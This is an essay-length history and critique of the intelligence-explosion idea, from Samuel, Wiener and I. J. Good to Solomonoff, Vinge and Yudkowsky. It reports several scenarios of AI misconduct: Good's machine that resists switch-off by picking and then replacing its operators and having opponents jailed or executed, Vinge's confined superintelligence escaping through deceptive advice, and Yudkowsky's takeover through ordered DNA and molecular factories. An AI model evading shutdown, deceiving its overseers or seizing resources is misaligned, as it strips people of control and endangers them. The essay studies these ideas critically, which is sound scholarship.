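Samuel had one copy of the program adjust its weights while it played against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the learning copy won, the other copy received its weights, so the learner next faced a stronger opponent. Better weights also made the look-ahead scores more reliable, and those scores guided the next adjustment. Each gain therefore helped produce another, making this an early working example of recursive improvement on a small scale.

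According to Samuel, the program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine play. Wiener put the time at ten to twenty hours. He also reported that the learning programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

The improvement levelled off well short of the best human players. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel had identified one reason in his paper. The program chose 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that he had written, and he had found no satisfactory way to make it invent its own. He also kept the weight on extra pieces fixed, to give the program a steady measure of how well it was doing. His program is good evidence that a machine can outplay its programmer, but it doesn't test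 closure, because Samuel supplied both the goal and the features.

### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener drew a more worrying conclusion from the checkers programs. In his May 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. People had dismissed Butler's warnings by saying that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it. Wiener thought learning machines had made this reply obsolete, because their tactics could surprise their builders.

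Wiener's first concern was speed. People might in principle understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has done it. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even if the brakes work perfectly. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

Wiener's second concern was that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner because nobody wants the bottles. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better make certain beforehand that the aim they give it "is the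 purpose which we really desire" and not just an imitation of it.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified.

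Samuel was right that learning does not give a machine a will of its own. His program played checkers for hours and never acquired any aim except to win. But Wiener's warning does not depend on a machine rebelling, since the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Samuel's reply is a better answer to Butler's fear of machines as a new master race than to Wiener's warning.

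The weak point in Samuel's reply is the phrase "subsidiary intentions". A programmer can specify a goal and some rules without foreseeing everything that follows from them. Samuel's own program, for example, had beaten him using weights he had not chosen. Turing had made the same argument about foresight ten years before Samuel's reply, in answer to Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. He called it a fallacy to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

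The geneticist George Price had already written a story about this problem in 1957. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the story is about an inventor who wants his robots to be kind but cannot put kindness into explicit rules. He gives them simple goals, such as finding fuel and staying in repair, and lets them work out further goals for themselves. They learn to torture and kill each other. In Samuel's terms, these are subsidiary intentions that the inventor did not want.

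Wiener's warning about stating purposes was sound as a general claim, but nobody had yet seen a learning machine cause harm by pursuing a mistaken purpose. The checkers programs used unexpected tactics, but they pursued the right goal and anyone could have switched them off. Wiener took his examples of mistaken purposes from fairy tales and an imaginary factory. The factory's owner finds out six months too late because nobody was checking, and a slow machine could have caused the same loss.

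Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, because he expected them to remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel acknowledged that computers had since exceeded many of the limits Wiener saw.

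Wiener also ranked the decisions in a game by level. At the lowest level a player chooses moves, at the next a strategy, and at the third a way of judging strategies, which includes deciding how far back the record of past games is still relevant. Machines with a fixed policy worked at the lowest level, and machines that improved their policy had begun to work at the second. Wiener saw no definite limit to the level machines could reach, although he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. But he wrote that each new level requires studying a much larger past. If he was right, learning how to learn needs far more experience than learning, which counts against the compounding assumption.

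### What happened to self-reproduction

The cyberneticists still wrote about self-reproduction, but it became a separate subject. Wiener added a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines to the 1961 edition of his book, but the chapter is mostly about learning. His example of reproduction was a circuit that imitates another circuit's behaviour. Taylor and Dorin object in *From Idea to Reality* that the copied circuit does nothing to bring about the copy. Ashby went further in 1962 and counted a yawn as self-reproducing, because one yawn leads to others in a suitable environment of people.

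In 1961 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask pointed out that when machines evolve together, each one's surroundings increasingly consist of other evolving machines. Competition could then keep driving them to change without a designer having to build in a reward for progress. This might have supplied the continuing pressure that von Neumann's design lacked, but Pask did not show that such machines would become more intelligent.

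In Moscow in the same year, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve into machines "of a higher degree of perfection than the originals", and whether they could set themselves problems that their makers had not given them. He saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't, since living things do both and he regarded living things as material systems. But he warned that cybernetics had studied only simple reflexes and formal logic, and not the vast range of human behaviour in between. Progress, he thought, might therefore take longer than many people expected.

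### The assumptions by the early 1960s

Learning replaced inheritance as the source of improvement, so machines no longer had to build successors to improve. Von Neumann's threshold concerned machines that build other machines, while Turing's pupil, Ashby's amplifier and Samuel's program each improved at a task without building anything. Wiener added that even a machine that is not hostile could be dangerous if given the wrong purpose. Turing expected machines to overtake people soon, whereas Wiener feared that a machine would act too fast for people to correct it, even if it never improved again.

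| Assumption | Turing | Ashby | Samuel's program | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not discussed | Not discussed | No | Not discussed |
| Design | By the experimenter | No, by trial and selection | No, by adjusting weights | No, by learning |
| Closure | No, it needs a teacher | Yes, once people set the aim | No, Samuel supplied the features | Partly, since people set the purpose |
| Compounding | Raised as a question | Not discussed | For a while, then it levelled off | Doubtful at higher levels |
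| Speed | Yes, in 1951 | Not discussed | Hours to beat its author | Yes, but speed of action |
| Generality | Hoped for | Yes, for any problem of selection | No, one game | The brain keeps a lead for a long time |
| Goal | Not discussed | No, the designer sets it | No | Yes, through badly stated purposes |
| Power | Yes, in 1951 | Not discussed | No | Yes, when people cannot step in quickly enough |

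## I. J. Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Between 1951 and 1965, I. J. Good developed an argument for expecting an intelligent machine to be good at designing intelligent machines. By the late 1950s there were theories about machines that build machines and working programs that learned, but neither gave a reason to expect this. Good was a mathematician and statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War.

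### How the wording developed

The idea first appears in Good (1951), a review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* of a book on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being a person's superior when it "could do its own programming". He thought such a machine might become a modern oracle, but he did not say that it would build a better machine.

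He took that step in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mainly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million. People could then put it to work "designing an even better machine", and he thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

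The lecture contains three ideas that Good left out of his famous 1965 paragraph. He compared engineers with evolution, which he called "extremely wasteful and blind", and suggested that intelligent control could produce an artificial brain much sooner. He also thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so the transition from poor machines to large numbers of excellent ones would be short. This reasoning does not depend on machines designing other machines. He favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

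Third, Good defined learning as a system changing its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. "Learning of type II" improves the method for changing the procedure, and higher types can follow. This comes close to recursive self-improvement as defined here, but Good used it to speculate about the layers of the brain and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion.

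In his 1962 essay, Good described a route to the explosion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, engineers could probably build one that matched a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one that matched or surpassed the infant Isaac Newton. People would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant that science would progress far faster than ever before, with huge medical advances every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

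By 1965 the explosion was one of intelligence itself, and the machine that set it off had a name and a definition.

### The argument step by step

An extract from a book by James Barrat, published by Gizmodo, calls Good's 1965 paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
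2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile.

Step 1 defines the machine without showing that it is possible. The definition also builds in two of the disputed assumptions. In the IBM lecture, the first machine only had to be "good enough", which left open how good that was. The 1965 version avoids the question of where the threshold lies by starting with a machine far above any human. It also makes the machine better than people at everything, which avoids the question of whether skill at design carries over to medicine or politics.

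The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

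Step 3 follows if the new machine is a better designer than whoever designed it. But the definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", and a large organization would design a machine costing $100 million. A machine could outperform each engineer in the organization and still make slower progress than all of them together. Good could have answered that people would build many copies, or that "far surpass" leaves a wide enough margin. Either way, the argument depends on comparing the machine with the whole research community, which the definition does not do.

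The largest gap is between steps 3 and 4. Every machine in a series can design a better one while the total improvement levels off, as it did at 21% in the arithmetic of rounds. An explosion requires the compounding assumption, which Good asserted with the word "unquestionably" but did not defend. He reasonably declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design their successors, but the size of each gain depends on those principles.

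Good had been less certain in 1962. He admitted then that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, in which case the best hope of explosive progress would be to breed more brilliant people, but he considered it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In a note, he gave one possible reason for a ceiling, which was that a brain with too many neurons might face "insuperable problems of organisation", as some businesses and countries do. This would also explain why people are not more intelligent, but Good preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head might make a person top-heavy, or that neurons might already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals.

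If the main limit on human intelligence is the size of the head, a machine can avoid it. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence stops at the human level, but it does not show that each improvement above that level makes the next one easier. An editor of the 1962 volume added that some scientific problems might occupy even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. If designing better minds is one of those problems, the explosion would be slow or would not happen.

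In his 1965 paper, Good suggested that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might do as well as a carelessly designed one of 10¹³. In that case, skill in design could replace 9,999 of every 10,000 components, but this gain could be made only once. A machine that was already well designed would need to find some other improvement, and Good's estimate does not show how large that would be.

Good also answered an objection raised by a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. Repeated improvement therefore does not require a series of separate machines.

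Step 5 depends on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not discuss the difficulty that people could trust this advice only if the machine was already honest and cooperative. His condition therefore assumes a large part of what the advice is supposed to achieve.

### The rest of the 1965 paper

Good discussed the intelligence explosion in only a few paragraphs of a long monograph, most of which is about the brain. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but said little to support this. He thought such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems caused by "microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves created. He later thought that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

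Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working at once. It would learn from rewards and punishments, as a child does. It would also need to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He thought most of the difficulty would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained partly by reinforcement, so he was right about the general approach. He also suggested that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which has not happened.

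Good's theory of the brain modified one by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a single thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for about half a second. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which remain active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds. The subassemblies that are still active help determine which assembly comes next.

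Good's example was a man reciting the digits of π from memory. If he knows only that the last digit was a 6, he cannot tell what follows, because many different digits follow a 6. But if subassemblies from the last six digits, 415926, are still active, they can together call up the next digit, 5. Similarly, related words share subassemblies, so thinking of one tends to bring the other to mind.

Good also argued that a machine would need to handle meaning because it would otherwise have to store too many links. If people could express each idea in a hundred ways, a machine that linked sentences would need 10,000 links for every one needed by a machine that linked ideas. The hundred was a guess, but the argument holds for any large number.

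Good's subassembly theory concerns how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine, so it doesn't support his claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. He presented the theory as speculation and gave no blueprint.

Good's remarks on cost were partly a joke. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he added that "the sign is uncertain". Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each might cost $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. On his valuation, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that much. This calculation assumes that the sign is positive. If the machine were equally likely to do a megakeynes of good or harm,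 its expected value would be zero.

Good concluded that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, as his guess of 1978 had. The failure is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't test his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after that machine exists.

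### Safeguards

Good returned to the dangers five years later in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In passages reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon justified starting the discussion, because the effects would be enormous. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

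He also explained why a plan to switch the machine off might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise their employers to pay them well. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Because the machine gains power through advice that people follow, it needs no weapons or factories at the start. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

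In the same paper, Good considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. He reasoned that if machines cannot be conscious, their society might be complex and interesting, but nobody would exist to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, higher than that of human societies in which most people live in misery.

By 1982 Good was asking how to design an ethical machine when philosophers had not settled the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years. He wrote that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This approach has the same difficulty as his 1965 docility condition, because people would have to trust the machine before they knew whether its ethics were sound.

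### What Good took from others

For the explosion, the 1965 paper cites only three works, all by Good himself: the 1951 review, the 1959 lecture and the 1962 essay. Its list of references includes Hebb, Ashby and Samuel, but not Turing or von Neumann. Good's earlier writings do name both men. They show the following debts:

| Possible source | What Good's writings record | What they do not record |
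|---|---|---|
| Turing | The 1951 review says that Turing had considered how to program a machine to think for itself. The 1962 essay opens with his 1950 article. | Any credit to Turing for machines that design better machines |
| Von Neumann | The 1959 lecture cites his work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. | Any mention of his self-reproducing machines or his complexity threshold |
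| McCulloch | The 1959 lecture cites his work with Walter Pitts on networks of neurons. | Any mention of his 1952 paper on robots |
| Science fiction | The 1965 paper says that few people outside science fiction had mentioned the explosion. | The title of any story |

Good therefore took at least part of his general question, whether a machine could think and program itself, from a discussion in which he knew Turing had taken part. His ideas also resembled Turing's in ways he did not acknowledge. Like Turing, he wanted to educate a machine as if it were a child. Turing had compared a mind to an atomic pile, and in 1965 Good referred to the control of the "cerebral atomic reactor". He had read Turing's article by then, so borrowing is plausible. But the shared metaphor is weak evidence of it, because scientists after 1945 could easily have thought of nuclear comparisons on their own.

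Good's wording more closely resembles von Neumann's. In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann said that above a "critical size" the process of machines building machines could become "explosive", and in 1959 Good used "critical size" and "explosion" within two paragraphs of each other. The 1949 lectures were not published until 1966, but Good could have read a shorter account in von Neumann's *The general and logical theory of automata*, a September 1948 lecture published in 1951. There von Neumann said that above a minimum level machines might "construct higher entities". *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the 1948 lecture as a precursor of Good's idea, but none of Good's four writings from 1951 to 1965 cites that lecture.

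Good and Turing had worked side by side, so they may well have talked about machines designing machines, but none of the four writings records such a conversation. Good did credit private remarks when he remembered them, including one by the mathematician Max Newman from 1946 on using a computer as "rough paper" and one by Wiener on the origin of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. His silence about Turing is therefore slight evidence that the idea did not come directly from Turing.

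### McCulloch's improving robots

The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came close to the argument six years before Good's lecture. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in September 1952, he asked whether machines could acquire rules of conduct by living among others. He imagined machines that want to play chess and to win. Nobody tells them the rules, but their opponents stop playing when a machine breaks one, so the machines learn them from experience.

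At the end of the paper, McCulloch turned to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which he knew from the 1948 lecture. He added that such a machine can learn, and could therefore build others "better adapted to its environment". Von Neumann had relied on accidental changes to the tape for improvement, but McCulloch's machine could use what it had learned when building its offspring.

McCulloch's idea combines learning with construction, which nobody discussed so far had done outside fiction. But Good's argument also needs each machine to be better at building the next one, and a machine better adapted to its surroundings need not be better at building machines. Good's argument also depends on speed, which McCulloch did not mention. McCulloch used the idea to suggest that human beings are themselves the product of a long evolution of robots, going back to "the primordial slime", and he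 made no prediction about future machines.

### Minsky and Solomonoff

Marvin Minsky made a similar claim in 1966. Once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". As the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, it would begin to show what people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. Good had also wanted the machine to know its own construction, but Minsky knew of self-improvement independently of Good, having signed the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which listed it as a research topic. His claim has the same gap as Good's, because a program that can improve itself might do so slowly.

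Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher on machine learning, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop for the whole summer, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expressed the idea of a runaway in equations. The notes to his essay cite Minsky but not Good.

He began with machines about as capable as a human researcher, and assumed that people would buy more of them as computers became cheaper. The machines would join the computer science community and help to make computers cheaper still. He used three quantities:

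- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

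In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, roughly the trend at the time.

The second equation can also be written as dx/dt = A × c × x. Multiplying by R, and replacing R × x with dc/dt, gives:

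R × dx/dt = A × c × dc/dt

The left side is the rate of change of R × x, and the right side is the rate of change of A × c²/2. Since c and x both start at 1, it follows that R × x = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Putting this into the first equation leaves one equation for the size of the community:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, growth is roughly proportional to c². A community ten times the original size would double in about seven months, and the next doubling would take about three and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Solomonoff called the end of that time the "infinity point". With R = 0.1, the infinity point comes after about 11 years, and cutting the spending to a tenth of that level delays it only to about 21 years.

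The infinity comes from the second equation, which is a strong form of the compounding assumption. It implies that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same total amount of research. If each doubling instead took twice as much research as the last, then with R = 0.1 the community would grow exponentially, eventually doubling about every five years. It would never reach infinity, and after 11 years it would be less than four times its original size.

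Solomonoff knew that the equations could not hold indefinitely. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and he identified the continuing fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he was relying on faith that more would be discovered. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Based on his estimates of hardware costs, that period would begin in about 2025 if the programs existed.

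Solomonoff's loop also differs from Good's in that no machine in the equations has to be more intelligent than a person. The growth comes from adding researchers and giving them cheaper computers. Solomonoff avoided the problem with Good's definition by comparing the machines with the whole research community rather than with one clever man. He thought the equations might understate the effect, because the parts of one large machine would cooperate better than separate people can.

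### What Good added and what he dropped

| Assumption | Good's position | The support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An ultraintelligent machine is above it | His definition |
| Design | Machines improve through deliberate design | Design is an intellectual activity |
| Closure | Machines design all later machines | None, and he did not discuss who would build them |
| Compounding | The explosion follows "unquestionably" | A bet that machine intelligence has no low ceiling |
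| Speed | Giant strides every month | The short transition at the critical size |
| Generality | The machine surpasses people at everything | His definition |
| Goal | Possible, so the machine must be docile | Machines might be selfish |
| Power | Yes, in 1970 | The machine could choose its operators and replace them |

Good added the design, generality and compounding assumptions to von Neumann's account, and he extended closure from building machines to inventing them. The design assumption was his most important addition because it explains why one improvement might lead to another. A better device D did not make von Neumann's machine any better at building, whereas a better mind might well be better at designing minds.

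Good dropped reproduction and selection, so improvement no longer depended on useful accidents spreading through a population. This avoided the problem that most random changes are fatal. He also dropped von Neumann's detailed account of how to turn a description into a working machine. Good's machine produces a better design, but he left out the factories, materials and time needed to build it.

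## How the intelligence explosion became a threat: Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. The writers who took up his idea from the 1990s onwards also expected runaway self-improvement, but they doubted that the machine would be docile.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, presented his version at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because he expected existing models of the world to stop working after it.

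Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that progress would speed up. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as large a step as the one from animals to humans. They would also speed up the creation of still more intelligent machines, so each generation would take less time to arrive than the last. The comparison shows that a new way of solving problems can be far faster than an old one, but Vinge gave no estimate of how much each generation would gain.

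Vinge thought that Good had understood the intelligence explosion but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. In one week of the masters' time, a prisoner would have about 19,000 years to come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge did not believe that speed alone was enough for every purpose, since a thousand years of a dog's thoughts might contain no human insight. But he expected the machines to think better as well as faster, which would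 make them even harder to confine.

Vinge also doubted that designers could build obedience into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted machine, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one. He expected bans to fail for the same reason. Each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

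The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment is a human, who naturally wants to escape. Vinge did not explain why a machine would want to. His argument gives good reason to doubt that confinement would hold a hostile machine, but it does not show that the machine would be hostile.

Vinge said what would count against his prediction. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, engineers would fail to automate hardware design, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computing power per dollar kept rising instead, although people still did most of the design work.

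### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Vinge found an earlier use of his term in an obituary of von Neumann by Stanislaw Ulam, the friend who had suggested the grid of cells for von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

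Ulam's sentence does not mention machines or intelligence, although many later accounts treat it as the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion. The sentence follows a passage in which von Neumann worries that people may one day lose interest in abstract science. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

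Even the word may not be von Neumann's. Ulam described the subject of the conversation without dating it or saying which of them used the term. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the obituary as "written in haste". Von Neumann's lectures on self-reproducing machines are much better evidence of what he thought machines might do.

### Faster computers and tiny factories

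The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached similar conclusions from trends in computer hardware. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly welcomed the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines.

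Hardware trends can continue without recursive self-improvement, as they did for decades through the work of human engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, once questioned Kurzweil about this. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Yudkowsky's account. Kurzweil had drawn a graph on which a $1,000 computer became as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same trend. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the second and third stages come about 15 and 45 years after the first.

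Good's argument implies that the curve should bend upwards once machines do the research. Suppose each doubling takes researchers 18 months of working time, and the researchers are programs running on the latest computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches an infinity point like Solomonoff's after three years. Yudkowsky considered this a useful illustration but not a realistic forecast, because he expected better programs to matter more than faster chips.

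Drexler added a way to build what the machines designed, which Good had left out. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any structure, including copies of themselves. Von Neumann had used self-reproduction to explain how machines could become more complicated, but an intelligent machine would use self-reproducing assemblers to carry out its plans quickly.

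*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described how this might happen. An AI system works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to make molecular factories, which then build faster processors. In a version on the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* page, tiny machines turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer.

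Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins, but no molecular factory followed. Predicting protein shapes, one of the steps in Yudkowsky's scenario, therefore did not need general intelligence, and the next step was harder than the scenario suggests.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code. It could start well below human ability in most respects, as long as it could improve its own design. Yudkowsky later wrote that Good's starting point, a machine far above any human, was sufficient for an intelligence explosion but much higher than necessary.

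In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found an institute to pursue this work. At first he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. Around 2001 he concluded that it would not, and that its designers would have to give it good goals from the start. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he now saw it as a reason for caution rather than haste.

A program that rewrites its own source code may stop improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it stops improving. A seed AI would have to keep finding new methods, and Yampolskiy knew of no working program that did so.

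In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online and set out his case for a sudden jump. In Yampolskiy's summary of Yudkowsky's terms, a "cascade" is one development leading to another, and a "cycle" is a cascade that helps the process that began it, so that the cascade can repeat. An "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to improve things. Most past improvement had not been recursive, because one thing improved another. Natural selection improved brains, for example, but those brains did not redesign themselves. A seed AI would redesign itself, so Yudkowsky did not expect it to follow earlier trends.

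Yudkowsky explained how suddenly AI might improve by comparing it to the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, while one that could gain as much by rewriting its software might improve very fast.

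Turing and Good had also compared minds to atomic piles. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody could make a similar calculation for intelligence.

### Evolution and science as evidence

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the compounding assumption into a question about returns. If a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, how much does it get back? He described three possible answers:

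- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain costs far more than the last. Even millions of minds as good as von Neumann's would achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries have gone.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems speed up economic growth gradually. The world economy might eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single system pulls far ahead.
- In an "intelligence explosion", one system's gains feed back so strongly and quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

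Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion mainly with evidence from human evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. He argued that if each improvement were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The increase in intelligence also came with only about a fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one.

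Yudkowsky found another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection should have favoured smaller brains, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Brains grew instead, so he inferred that improvements in how the brain worked had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

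He then asked what would happen if a mind improved itself, supplying the effort that natural selection had supplied from outside. In a simple model, intelligence depends on the total effort that has gone into improving it. Natural selection supplies effort at a constant rate, while a self-improving machine supplies it at a rate equal to its own intelligence.

| Intelligence is proportional to | Constant effort from outside | Effort from the machine itself |
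|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of total effort | Growth slows down | Growth still slows down |
| The square root of total effort | Growth slows down | Straight-line growth |
| Total effort | Straight-line growth | Exponential growth |
| The square of total effort | Growth speeds up | Infinite within a finite time |

Yudkowsky thought the fossil record fitted the third row or something a little steeper. He therefore expected a self-improving machine either to get stuck early or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between. But if returns follow the square root, the machine improves steadily. Whether that middle range is narrow depends on whether the curve he saw in evolution also applies to machines.

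There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the pressure on early humans to become more intelligent probably increased over time, so progress could have stayed steady even as further improvements became harder. Fossil skulls show the size of a brain but not how well it worked. Different things are difficult for evolution and for engineers, so what natural selection achieved cannot show how hard a programmer would find the same improvement. Finally, people can observe only a planet where intelligence did evolve, so it may have been much harder to evolve than its history on Earth suggests.

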